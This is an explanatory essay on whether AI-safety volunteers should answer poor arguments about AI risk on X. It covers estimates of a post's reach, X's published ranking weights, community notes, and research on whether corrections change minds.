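# Answering bad arguments about AI safety on social media: reach, persuasion, volunteer time and community notes

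## The proposal to answer bad AI arguments online, and the case against it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the public argument about it takes place on X (formerly Twitter), where researchers, company executives, critics and amateurs post, and some of their posts about AI risk are badly argued. For several years, people who care about AI safety have disagreed about whether to answer these posts. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many people see a reply and whether it changes their minds, and partly about what a volunteer's time and attention are worth.

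A volunteer who doesn't work in AI safety and has a free hour in the evening might see a post on X with the argument that AI cannot be dangerous because we can always turn it off. The post has already been shared thousands of times. The volunteer can ignore it, reply to it, write something of their own, or propose a community note.

### The four options

An impression is one appearance of an X post on a screen, which X displays to users as a view. An impression does not mean that anyone read the post, and one person who scrolls past it three times can produce three impressions. Reach, the number of different people who see the post, is therefore usually smaller than the view count.

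Ignoring a bad post takes no time and gives it no extra attention, but its readers then find no answer beneath it. A reply is attached to the post it answers, so it mostly reaches people who open the exchange: the original author, committed readers who already hold and often defend the author's view, and onlookers who read without joining in. A separate post goes first to the volunteer's own followers, who may be few. A quote post shows the original message inside the volunteer's comment, so it also spreads the bad argument to people who had not seen it.

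A community note is a short, sourced text written by volunteers. X shows it under a post when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, Bakker et al., 2025) calls the judgement of a diverse body of human raters the programme's foundational principle. Most notes are never shown publicly. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an R Street Institute study of the seven months to March 2026, reports that 8.9 percent of notes by humans and 18.0 percent of notes by AI systems were shown.

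### The proposal and its critics

In 2024, a proposal to organise replies to bad AI arguments circulated on forums where people worried about AI risk write for one another. It said that sympathetic readers should join the AI discussion on X, opening an account if necessary, and use community notes. Part of its appeal was that it needed no research skill. Readers who could not do technical work had few ways to help that many others could copy, and the proposal perhaps gave them a small one.

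Its supporters also had a theory of how a civil minority might win. A volunteer would write at length, stay conciliatory while opponents turned nasty, point out the nastiness now and then, and wait for onlookers to notice who was being reasonable. JWS praised two people for something close to this in *JWS's Shortform*. Matt Reardon had kept pushing back on egregious attacks on effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, when doing so was no fun at all. Jacques Thibodeau, an alignment researcher, had built connections with people on X who were sceptical of safety work or hostile to it. This account comes from an admirer and doesn't count how many minds were changed, but it does suggest that the conciliatory style is possible on X.

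The sharpest objection was that using X makes people think less clearly, whether or not their replies persuade anyone. On this view, X draws its users into a fast loop of posting and seeking approval, and regular readers begin to think like the posts they read, in brief, vague terms, without context, and with attention to status and conflict. Researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, depend on clear thinking and so, by this argument, should stay off X altogether.

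Defenders answered that only a small share of the people reading the proposal were alignment researchers. They said many of the others already used X or had spare time they would otherwise spend on something of little value, so the work would displace nothing important. The critics replied that their main concern had always been the damage heavy use of X does to anyone's habits of thought, rather than the lost time. They argued that most people would still be worse off if they gave up clear thinking for influence there.

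A later compromise was for volunteers to think and write elsewhere, and use X only to post the result. Critics allowed that this was less harmful because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. But the compromise covers only finished threads and links to longer articles, which suits people writing their own posts. Answering a stranger's bad argument is back-and-forth almost by definition, unless the volunteer replies once and leaves. Community notes fit the compromise better, since a note has to make sense on its own.

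Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raise other objections. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA* describes able researchers spending hours in long threads correcting bad-faith readings of their own work, and calls this a terrible use of their minds. The objection is strong for researchers but weaker for volunteers with a free evening. *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* argues that people who encounter enough hostile or confused critics can start to feel that their own position is virtuous, merge separate objections into one imagined opponent, and dismiss a better argument on sight because it resembles a bad one. The essay borrows the term "idea inoculation" for this last effect. It rests mostly on its author's own experience, and the author had become less worried by the time it was published. It is also addressed to people who want criticism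 to improve their work, and grants that someone defending a project may have to deal with bad criticism at length.

Accelerationists hold that AI should be developed as fast as possible and that warnings of catastrophe are mistaken or harmful. Some people in AI safety feared that their quarrel with accelerationists was turning into a tribal conflict that would damage their own judgement and future AI policy. More volunteers could ease this conflict or make it worse, depending on how they write.

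Staying off X also leaves time for other kinds of advocacy. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public and sends unsolicited emails to politicians. By Alfour's count, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them came to support its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. No comparable tally exists for replies on X. However, ControlAI is an organised campaign with an advertising budget, and a volunteer could not easily do the same work in a spare hour.

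In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński also call for more public speech, but they want people inside AI companies to state their own position rather than rebut someone else's. They address those who joined the companies to make them safer and who privately think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous. They argue that these people should say so openly and support a ban on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

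The second half of the 2024 proposal predates a large change to Community Notes. In July 2025, X began to let people submit notes written by software. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so volunteers may now be needed more as raters than as writers.

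### Who is listening

Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about who reads the bad arguments. One person on the safety side gathered screenshots of 20 posts attacking the field, many poorly reasoned and some plain insults, and described them as influential and widely circulated among researchers who build more capable AI. If that is right, leaving the posts unanswered does harm, because their readers are the people who would have to put safety measures into practice.

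Others doubted this because they thought a typical machine-learning researcher would not see such posts, with one or two exceptions. To them, the posts looked more like in-jokes from a small scene around effective altruism. They added that it was a separate question whether the typical researcher finds extinction risk silly, and that this could not be settled from the screenshots. Readers also objected to the sampling. Anyone who searches X for hostility toward any target will find it, so 20 hostile posts don't show how common hostility is. A few thought the collection was mild by X's standards and took that as good news.

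Later evidence partly supports both views. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), the people who make AI news often debate and explain it on X before anyone else catches up, and the chief executives of Nvidia and Apple have recently joined. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X with a thread about his safety concerns, and the post drew more than 100 million views. Axios also reports that AI enthusiasts remain a tiny subset of X's users, who numbered about 125 million a day on mobile devices in January 2026. Influential people are certainly on the site, but that doesn't show that they see replies from unknown accounts. Coxon's post is weak evidence on this question because he was an insider resigning from a leading company.

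*AI discourse analyzed*, a 2025 exercise, mapped the influential core more closely. It began with about 50 hand-picked accounts, used who follows whom to find others with standing in the network, and left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. It then used an AI model to summarise the views in some 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts. Grouping the accounts by those summaries produced five camps. One thinks catastrophic risk is real but manageable with good institutions, and another expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default. A third wants to scale up AI and fix safety problems along the way, a fourth puts its trust in open models, and a fifth doubts that current systems lead to AGI and cares more about present harms. The choice of starting accounts affects the result, and the method identifies who posts rather than who reads. But safety advocates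 and their critics appear in one connected network, which is some evidence against the idea that the two sides never meet.

Impressions of the balance between accelerationists and AI safety advocates on Twitter are even more tentative. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* thought it wild that the two sides seemed evenly matched, but invited correction.

### Three kinds of bad argument

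"Bad argument" covers at least three things, and the remedies differ.

The plainest kind of bad argument is a false factual claim, such as one about what a bill says. *SB 1047 our side of the story* recounts that SB 1047, a California bill, would have forced AI companies to take steps against AI-caused catastrophe. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. One dispute concerned its "full shutdown" provision. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves a proposed note from August 2024, whose writer pointed out that the bill's definition covered only copies "controlled by a developer", so an openly released model would fall outside the original developer's duty. The writer linked to the bill's text, which anyone could check.

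Birdwatch Archive also keeps a September 2024 entry in which another contributor argued that a different post about SB 1047 needed no note. The contributor conceded that the bill was aimed at the largest models, but said its liability standards would affect any model-maker sued over misuse. That is a prediction about courts rather than a claim about the bill's wording, so a link to the statute does not settle it.

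A weak inference is harder to answer, because the premise may be true while the conclusion does not follow. The standard example is "We can always turn it off", since computers do have off switches. The usual reply is that humans can be stopped too, so against a more capable opponent what matters is who acts first. Developers who must keep switching a system off also get no useful work from it, and meanwhile the technology spreads until somebody connects a dangerous system to the internet. Each of these steps needs defending, and 280 characters is not enough room to do so. Short replies give readers little evidence either way about a claim that is not obvious to begin with.

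Stock answers can also be wrong. One popular answer to the suggestion that people will "merge" with AI compares an unsafe AI inside the body to a virus. But people who make the suggestion generally mean a fast link between brain and computer, which the answer doesn't address. Another stock answer is that a superintelligent AI would kill people for the atoms in their bodies. A reader sympathetic to the cause objected that most other atoms are far easier to collect, since people can run away or fight back. The reader later partly withdrew the objection, but still held that sceptics spot-check a surprising argument and discard the rest if one detail is wrong.

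The remaining kind is a disputed forecast or value judgement. During the week of Coxon's resignation, another Anthropic employee put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Such a figure is often called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. A critic who calls the figure absurd may be mistaken, but no existing document would prove the critic wrong. Evidence alone also doesn't refute someone who thinks it would be fine for machines to replace humanity. A commenter on *Focusing on bad criticism* concluded that naming a fallacy takes only a moment, but that arguing over basic values is rarely worthwhile except between people who expect a long relationship. The claim about fallacies is too optimistic in the case of the off-switch argument.

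Community notes work better for some of these cases than for others. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* reports that a note appears only if people with differing opinions agree that the post is misleading, which they often do not on divisive subjects. Some contributors also object on principle. In a June 2024 entry in Birdwatch Archive, one complained that people were using notes to make political points that belonged in replies.

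Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments that correct a false claim and then measure belief, but far fewer on arguments about AI risk. Forecasts also have no agreed right answer against which to score a change of mind. A volunteer cannot assume that a result about correcting misquoted bills applies to arguments about off switches, let alone to arguments about p(doom).

### What the decision depends on

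Four quantities matter for any of the options: the number of people reached (R), the share of them who change their minds (d), how long the change lasts (t), and the hours the work takes (h). As a rough measure,

value per hour = (R × d × t) / h.

A hypothetical example shows how reach, persuasion, time spent and duration interact. A reply that takes 20 minutes, reaches 600 people and persuades one in 200 of them changes three minds, or nine per hour of work. A careful post that takes three hours, reaches 20,000 people and persuades one in 1,000 changes 20 minds, or slightly under seven per hour. If the reply's effect lasts a week and the post's lasts a month, the post has about three times the effect per hour of work once duration is counted.

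The share d can be negative if a clumsy answer pushes readers away or a quote post spreads the claim it was meant to rebut. Ten researchers at a leading laboratory may also matter more than 1,000 strangers to someone who hopes to influence AI companies. In that case, R has to be split by audience and each part weighted. Those who recommend leaving X would add to h the harm to the volunteer's own thinking, which isn't measured in hours.

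## Estimating how many people a post reaches

A volunteer can estimate reach better than the other three quantities in that formula before writing anything. X shows a view count on every post, including other people's, and in August 2026 it published much of the code that ranks its main feed. However, a view count can include the same person more than once, and the code scores posts without estimating how many people will see them.

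### How X picks an audience

X opens by default to its main feed, For You, which software assembles separately for each person. The software first gathers candidate posts, which are recent posts by accounts the person follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the person has recently engaged with. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* puts this engagement history at 128 posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes one request in which scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and X displays 35 of those.

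A post by someone with 5,000 followers competes for a place in the feed of each follower who opens the app while the post is recent, so it won't appear on all 5,000 screens. The average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today, so many people never reach the last of their 35 posts.

For each pair of viewer and post, a model estimates the probability of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability (p) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

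score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post −234. Suppose a stranger has a 2 percent chance of liking a post about AI risk and a 0.3 percent chance of replying, which together add 0.025 to its score. A one-in-1,000 chance that the stranger taps "not interested" subtracts 0.043, making the total negative and placing the post below every post with a positive score. A small risk of annoying someone can therefore outweigh a larger chance of a like or reply, which is a handicap for posts on a grim subject once they reach people who don't follow it.

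The weights apply to predictions of what a particular viewer will do, not to counts of the likes or reports a post has already received. People often misread this. After the August release, some claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). The weights also change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the weights in a release from shortly after 24 November as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

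X then multiplies the sum by 0.75 for every post except original posts (not replies or reposts) from accounts the viewer follows. If several posts by one author compete for the same feed, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent, down to a floor of 25 percent, so several posts in one evening partly compete with each other.

Small accounts get some help. The August code could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. By Mick's reading, the newer version tests new original posts from accounts with up to 50,000 followers, but only on people who read the post's language.

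Mutual followers get a larger advantage. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026 X began to favour posts by people who follow each other. In the August code, a mutual follow raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20, but only for original posts. A volunteer whose followers are mostly people they follow back will probably reach more people than their follower count suggests.

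Separate filters determine whether X may show a post at all, and 26 of their checks apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. A spam filter tuned to catch nearly all spam can therefore remove a post from strangers' feeds while followers still see it. According to Tesla Mag's *Vos posts X sont-ils bridés ?*, a settings page called "Under the Hood" has, since 30 October 2026, listed which of a user's posts carry a label that limits their visibility. Only accounts at least a year old with ten or more posts in the previous month can use it, so someone who joins X to answer bad arguments can't check for the first year.

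X's published code helps explain how posts are ranked, but it can't predict how many views a post will get. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts through the 2025 release and found 13 places where the running code relied on something X had left out, including the real values of the ranking weights. The August 2026 release supplied weights. X still withholds the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule-breaking, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

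### How quickly a post fades

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured how fast views arrive. In January 2023, shortly after Twitter made view counts public, they collected 22,144 posts within seconds of publication and checked each post's view count 99 times over about half an hour. They tracked a second set of about 5,000 posts for 11 hours and checked them again at 24 hours. On average, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting. The median half-life, the time a post took to collect half of its first day's views, was 79.5 minutes. Two-thirds of posts gained 10 percent or less between the end of the first day and the end of the third, and about one in 20 gained more than 50 percent.

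These measurements predate the current ranking system, but later code also favours fresh posts. The 2025 release discarded any post older than 48 hours, according to Bekavac and Mayer. The August 2026 code sets age limits that vary by the source of the post. A volunteer who finds a typical post 80 minutes after publication has probably missed half of the people who will ever see it. Posts that people keep sharing fade more slowly.

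*Cascades* (2017) found that almost all impressions on Twitter at the time came from the author's followers and the followers of those followers, so reposts rarely carried a post further. X now recommends posts to people with no such connection to the author, which loosens this limit. A repost by someone with a large following is still one of the main ways for a small account to reach beyond its own readers.

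### Why the average is far above the typical post

After about half an hour, the more than 21,000 posts in the January 2023 sample had an average of 46.2 views and a median of 7. About 15.6 percent had no views, and about 0.5 percent had more than 1,000. The most-viewed post had 43,870 views, about 4 percent of the sample's total. A few posts with very high view counts pull the average well above what an ordinary post gets.

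The median is a better estimate of how many people the next post will reach. The average is better for someone who plans to write many posts and cares about their total reach, because it includes the rare posts that spread widely. But the average is hard to estimate from a short history. An average from 30 posts is probably too low if none of them spread widely, and will be far too high if one happened to.

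Pfeffer and colleagues left breaking down views by number of followers for later work. Their sample also covered every kind of account, so its overall figures are a poor guide to the views an account with 5,000 followers would get. A volunteer can get better figures by listing the views on their own last 50 original posts and last 50 replies, then working out the median and average of each group. It is best to leave out anything from before mid-July 2026, when X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with too many posts from accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

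### Links, reading time and paid accounts

A volunteer correcting a false claim usually wants to link to a source. In the August code, the chance that a viewer opens a link had a weight of 0.2, less than half that of a like. This doesn't prove that X penalizes posts with links, since a good link may also get replies and shares. In the newer code, Mick found a 70 percent cut for strangers' posts that draw far more link clicks than usual, but X had it switched off.

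X's code now reveals less about how payment affects reach than it did in 2023. That year's version multiplied the scores of paying authors by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release no longer applied those multipliers. Paid status was instead one input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X could see its effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained, in discussing the 2023 version, that even an explicit multiplier is hard to convert into views. Doubling a score might move a post from 400th place to 200th, where nobody sees it either way, or from 40th to fifth.

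In October 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, announced models that are better at predicting how long people will look at a post and at finding posts they will read to the end. This may help patient explanations. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold attention just as well, and that X hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives the new models.

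### A worked estimate for 5,000 followers

Suppose a volunteer with 5,000 followers finds that an original post typically gets 1,000 impressions. The other numbers are also assumptions, and anyone repeating the exercise should use their own. Each viewer sees the post 1.25 times on average. Of the people who see an ordinary post, 40 percent read it, and only a quarter of those readers don't already agree, because most followers are sympathetic. A post that spreads widely gets 100,000 impressions. Its audience is mostly strangers, so a smaller share (25 percent) read it, but a larger share of the readers (60 percent) don't already agree.

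| | Ordinary post | Post that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Different people | 800 | 80,000 |
| People who read it | 320 | 20,000 |
| Readers who don't already agree | 80 | 12,000 |

An ordinary post gets 1,000 views and reaches 80 readers whose minds it could change. If one post in 50 spreads and reaches 12,000 such readers, the 50 posts together reach 49 × 80 + 12,000 = 15,920, or about 318 per post. That average is four times what an ordinary post reaches, and three-quarters of it comes from the one post that spreads.

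The average depends heavily on the rare post that spreads. If one post in 200 spreads, the average falls to about 140. If one in 50 spreads but gets only 20,000 impressions, the average falls to about 126. At one chance in 50, a volunteer who writes 20 posts has a 67 percent chance that none will spread, and after 50 posts the chance is still 36 percent. Many volunteers will therefore reach far fewer readers than the average without having done anything wrong.

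These totals count readings. Regular followers will read many of the 50 posts, so the number of different people is smaller than the sum.

### A reply under a large account

A reply draws its readers from the audience of the post it answers. Suppose a well-known account posts a bad argument that gets 200,000 impressions from 160,000 people, and 2 percent of those people, or 3,200, open the replies. If the volunteer's reply is near the top, perhaps a quarter of them, or 800, see it. If half of those 800 read it and 60 percent of the readers don't already agree, the reply reaches 240 of the people the volunteer wants to reach, three times as many as the ordinary post. If the reply is below a hundred others and only one in 50 of the people who open the replies sees it, it reaches 19.

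So position and timing matter more than the size of the account. If half of the views have already happened when the volunteer arrives, the 240 becomes 120. The published weights are for the For You feed, so they don't show how X orders replies beneath a post. But view counts on replies are public, so a volunteer can get better numbers than these by spending a few minutes checking how many views strangers' replies got under the same account's earlier posts.

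A reply can also appear in the feeds of the volunteer's own followers, but it is less likely to do so than an original post. Under the defaults in the 2025 code, a reply by someone the viewer didn't follow had its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which left 56 percent of it. The August 2026 code also keeps only the highest-scoring post when several from one conversation qualify, so a volunteer who writes six replies in a thread gets at most one of them into any given feed.

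Many of the people who open the replies under an accelerationist's post follow its author, so the 240 will include some committed readers.

### When an answer spreads the post it answers

In the For You feed, X shows a reply together with the post it answers, and drops the reply if that post fails to load. So every follower who sees the volunteer's reply there also sees the bad argument, just as with a quote post.

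How much this matters depends on how many people have already seen the argument. A quote post that gets 1,000 impressions adds half a percent to the exposure of an argument that already has 200,000, but it would take an argument with 300 impressions to 1,300. Quoting an obscure post to refute it therefore mostly spreads its argument, while quoting a post that everyone in the field has seen adds little to its reach. A volunteer who thinks an obscure argument needs an answer can restate it in a separate post without naming or quoting its author.

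Replies may also teach the ranking model to show people more of what makes them angry. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed put engagement ahead of everything else. Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, replied that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest cause, because angry replies led people to see more of the same content. He said the July change in favour of mutual followers had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him and adds that its writer's own feed suggested otherwise. Bier also called the change a fifteenfold boost, but the August code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the boost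 fourfold.

Bier's admission supports the advice not to reply to provocateurs, but it doesn't show that one reply adds much to a post's reach. The formula gives a post no fixed bonus for each reply it receives. The clearest effect is probably on the volunteer, whose recent replies help determine which posts the software finds next. Someone who answers accelerationists every evening will see more of their posts, which supports part of the critics' worry about what X does to its users' attention.

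According to Mick, X now also labels posts that push people to respond, and X says it stops counting predicted replies in their favour. The public code doesn't include the last switch needed for this, so the rule may not yet be in force. If it is, a provocative post that pushes for replies will gain less from them than it did in the summer.

### Who is on X

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 and found that 18 percent ever use X, compared with 84 percent for YouTube. X use is more common among people under 30 (31 percent) than those over 64 (7 percent), among men (23 percent) than women (14 percent), and among college graduates (22 percent) than people with no more than a high-school education (14 percent). It is almost equally common among Republicans (20 percent) and Democrats (19 percent), counting people who lean toward each party.

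X is a poor place to reach the public at large, since four in five American adults never use it. But about 57 percent of its users regularly get news there, a higher share than on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, according to an earlier Pew finding cited in PC-Tablet's *Pew Report Shows X Holds Steady in US Social Media Race*.

Defenders of posting on X usually grant this but argue that the total is the wrong measure. A few journalists, legislative aides and AI researchers can do more about AI risk than thousands of other readers, so if those few are on X, a post with 800 viewers may still be worthwhile. This argument depends on such people being on X and reading posts by unknown accounts.

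AI researchers are the easiest group to find on X, since many post there under their own names. The evidence on journalists and legislative aides is more indirect. Pew doesn't break its figures down by occupation, and a high share of college graduates and news readers is only weak evidence that these groups are present. ControlAI's briefings in Britain show that legislators can also be reached in other ways.

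X's ranking system gives the second part some support. It chooses strangers' posts to show each person based on what that person has recently engaged with, so a post about AI is more likely to reach an AI researcher than a random user. But an unknown author's post starts with a 25 percent cut and competes with thousands of candidates for each place. The advantage for mutual followers suggests a slower route, in which the volunteer first gets a few researchers or reporters to follow them back. Jacques Thibodeau has connections of this kind with sceptics of safety work, and forming them took more than a one-off reply.

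Influential people supply more than half of a post's value only if s × k is greater than about 1, where s is their share of the post's readers and k is the number of ordinary readers that one of them is worth. If one reader in 200 is influential, each has to be worth about 200 others. In the worked example, 320 people read an ordinary post, so an average of 1.6 of them would be influential, and many posts will reach one such person or none. Someone who hopes to influence a leading laboratory might well put k at 1,000, and then those one or two readers outweigh all the rest.

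Volunteers can partly check s by looking at who follows them and who replies. This misses influential people who read without following or replying, so finding no reporters or researchers is only weak evidence that none are reading.

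## Whether corrections change the minds of committed readers

Some people who read the replies to an accelerationist's post already agree with it, and a few defend it in public. Psychologists and political scientists have spent two decades testing whether corrections change the minds of people like these, mostly using false claims about politics and health. The larger, more recent experiments found that corrections usually reduce belief in the claim, but the effect is modest, fades within weeks and seldom extends to the reader's wider views. Before those experiments, the popular view was that corrections only harden such readers.

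### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) proposed that this habit could cause a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it disputes. Someone who argues hard enough against a correction may end up with more reasons for the original belief than they started with, and so believe it more strongly.

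The first experiment in Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's "When Corrections Fail" took place in autumn 2005 with 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the report also included a correction, which described an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32 percent agreed without the correction and 64 percent agreed with it. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with it.

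The 33 conservatives were split between two groups, so the backfire depends on a handful of answers. Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version the following spring, in a round of experiments with 197 students, but this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggested that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, that conservatives may have cared less about the issue, or that the new wording had changed the answers. They also told some students that the article came from the *New York Times* and others that it came from Fox News, which made no detectable difference.

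### Larger tests find almost no backfire

Wood and Porter (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues, on which backfire should appear, and reused the Iraq article. None of the 52 corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections improved accuracy on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. According to Poynter's interview with the researchers (2016), an early version of the study had found one backfire in 36 issues, again over Iraq's weapons. They told Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. So motivated reasoning affected how far people moved, but not in which direction.

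*Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. They found no backlash, even under conditions that should in theory produce it. These studies compare group averages, so they can't rule out that a few individuals become more committed to their views. But fear that corrections generally backfire is no longer a good reason to leave a false claim unanswered.

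The best estimate of how far a correction moves people during a political contest comes from the 2020 American election. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight experiments in the election's last two months, with 17,629 participants. For each of three topics, they randomly assigned participants to see nothing, a widely shared piece of misinformation, or the misinformation followed by a PolitiFact fact-check. Everyone then rated the claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The misinformation raised belief by 4.3 points on average, and adding the fact-check lowered it by 10.5. Of 24 tests, 20 showed a statistically significant drop and none showed a backfire.

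Members of both parties moved toward the truth, but Democrats moved further than Republicans when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own side. One explanation Coppock and colleagues offer is that the false claims favouring Republicans had circulated more widely, so Republicans had more often seen them before the experiment. If that is right, readers who have seen an argument many times on X will be harder to persuade than those seeing it for the first time.

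### What the meta-analyses measured

A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, which pooled the results of many studies, is often cited as evidence that correcting misinformation about science doesn't work. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) traces that conclusion to the pooling of two different effects.

Suppose people rate a claim at 30 out of 100 before they see any misinformation, at 70 afterwards, and at 50 after a correction. The correction removed 20 of the 40 points that the misinformation added, and 20 remain. The meta-analysis counted what corrections removed as positive and what remained as negative, then averaged the two. In this example the average is zero, although the correction removed half of the added belief. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) makes the same criticism and uses the original data to separate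 the two effects.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their method in a published reply. They had wanted to measure whether corrections eliminate false beliefs, and they never said that corrections do nothing. There they put the effect of correction on its own at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.50. At that size, about 65 percent of uncorrected people believe the claim more strongly than the average corrected person does. The true effect may be smaller, because they also found signs that studies with ineffective corrections were missing from the published record. Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much.

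*Debunking*, their earlier meta-analysis with colleagues, covered 52 sets of results from 6,878 people and found much larger effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. It also found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim, as someone who has spent months defending a position on X will have done.

Belief in conspiracy theories is probably closer to entrenched belief than belief in ordinary political claims is. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz of 273 results from attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. The average effect was 0.16, less than half of Chan and Albarracín's figure for science.

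### Why false beliefs persist anyway

Many false beliefs persist despite repeated correction, which raises doubt about whether corrections work. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) wrote that journalists and other researchers had made too much of his 2010 result, since the correction had backfired in only two of five experiments. He offered other explanations for why false beliefs last.

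The effect of a correction can fade, even when the correction is about as conclusive as it can be. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to where it started.

Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A reply on X partly avoids this problem because it appears directly beneath the claim.

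Nyhan also points to politicians and media figures who keep repeating the claim to their own side, so one correction competes with many repetitions. Similarly, a volunteer might answer the off-switch argument about AI once, while a reader who follows a dozen accelerationists sees it every week. Nyhan concludes that the best remedy is to get prominent people to stop making the false claim. By that reasoning, persuading one influential accelerationist to drop a bad argument would help more than posting many replies to it, but such people are probably among the hardest to persuade.

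### Belief, attitude, behaviour and durability

Studies that seem to disagree about whether corrections work often measure different outcomes. Suppose a reader who opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, thought its shutdown duty covered openly released models. A volunteer shows them the bill's text, and they accept that it didn't. Their belief has changed, but their attitude may not have, because they may still oppose the bill for other reasons. Their behaviour may not change either, and they may go on sharing posts against it. A month later, they may have forgotten the exchange and be repeating the original claim.

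In this research, corrections change beliefs much more than attitudes. Coppock and colleagues also asked participants how warmly they felt, from 0 to 100, toward the people and institutions the claims were about. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports a corrected shift of 0.80 points, about a thirteenth of the shift in belief. An earlier experiment by Nyhan and others found that a fact-check of a false claim by Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing what they thought of him. This makes sense if people support a politician, or oppose a regulation, for many reasons and the correction removes only one.

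Corrections are less likely to change behaviour than beliefs. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a study of vaccine rumours on X, describes a randomised trial in which corrections reduced false beliefs about vaccines but didn't necessarily make people more willing to be vaccinated.

Coppock and colleagues originally reported that 66 percent of a fact-check's effect remained after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks, and people may still quote those figures. The errata correct them to 48.9 percent and 34.3 percent, and the second estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the six corrections tracked for more than two weeks, only one still had a detectable effect. The percentages compare people who saw both the misinformation and the fact-check with people who saw neither. The immediate difference between those two groups was about six points (10.5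 minus 4.3), so roughly three points remained a week later.

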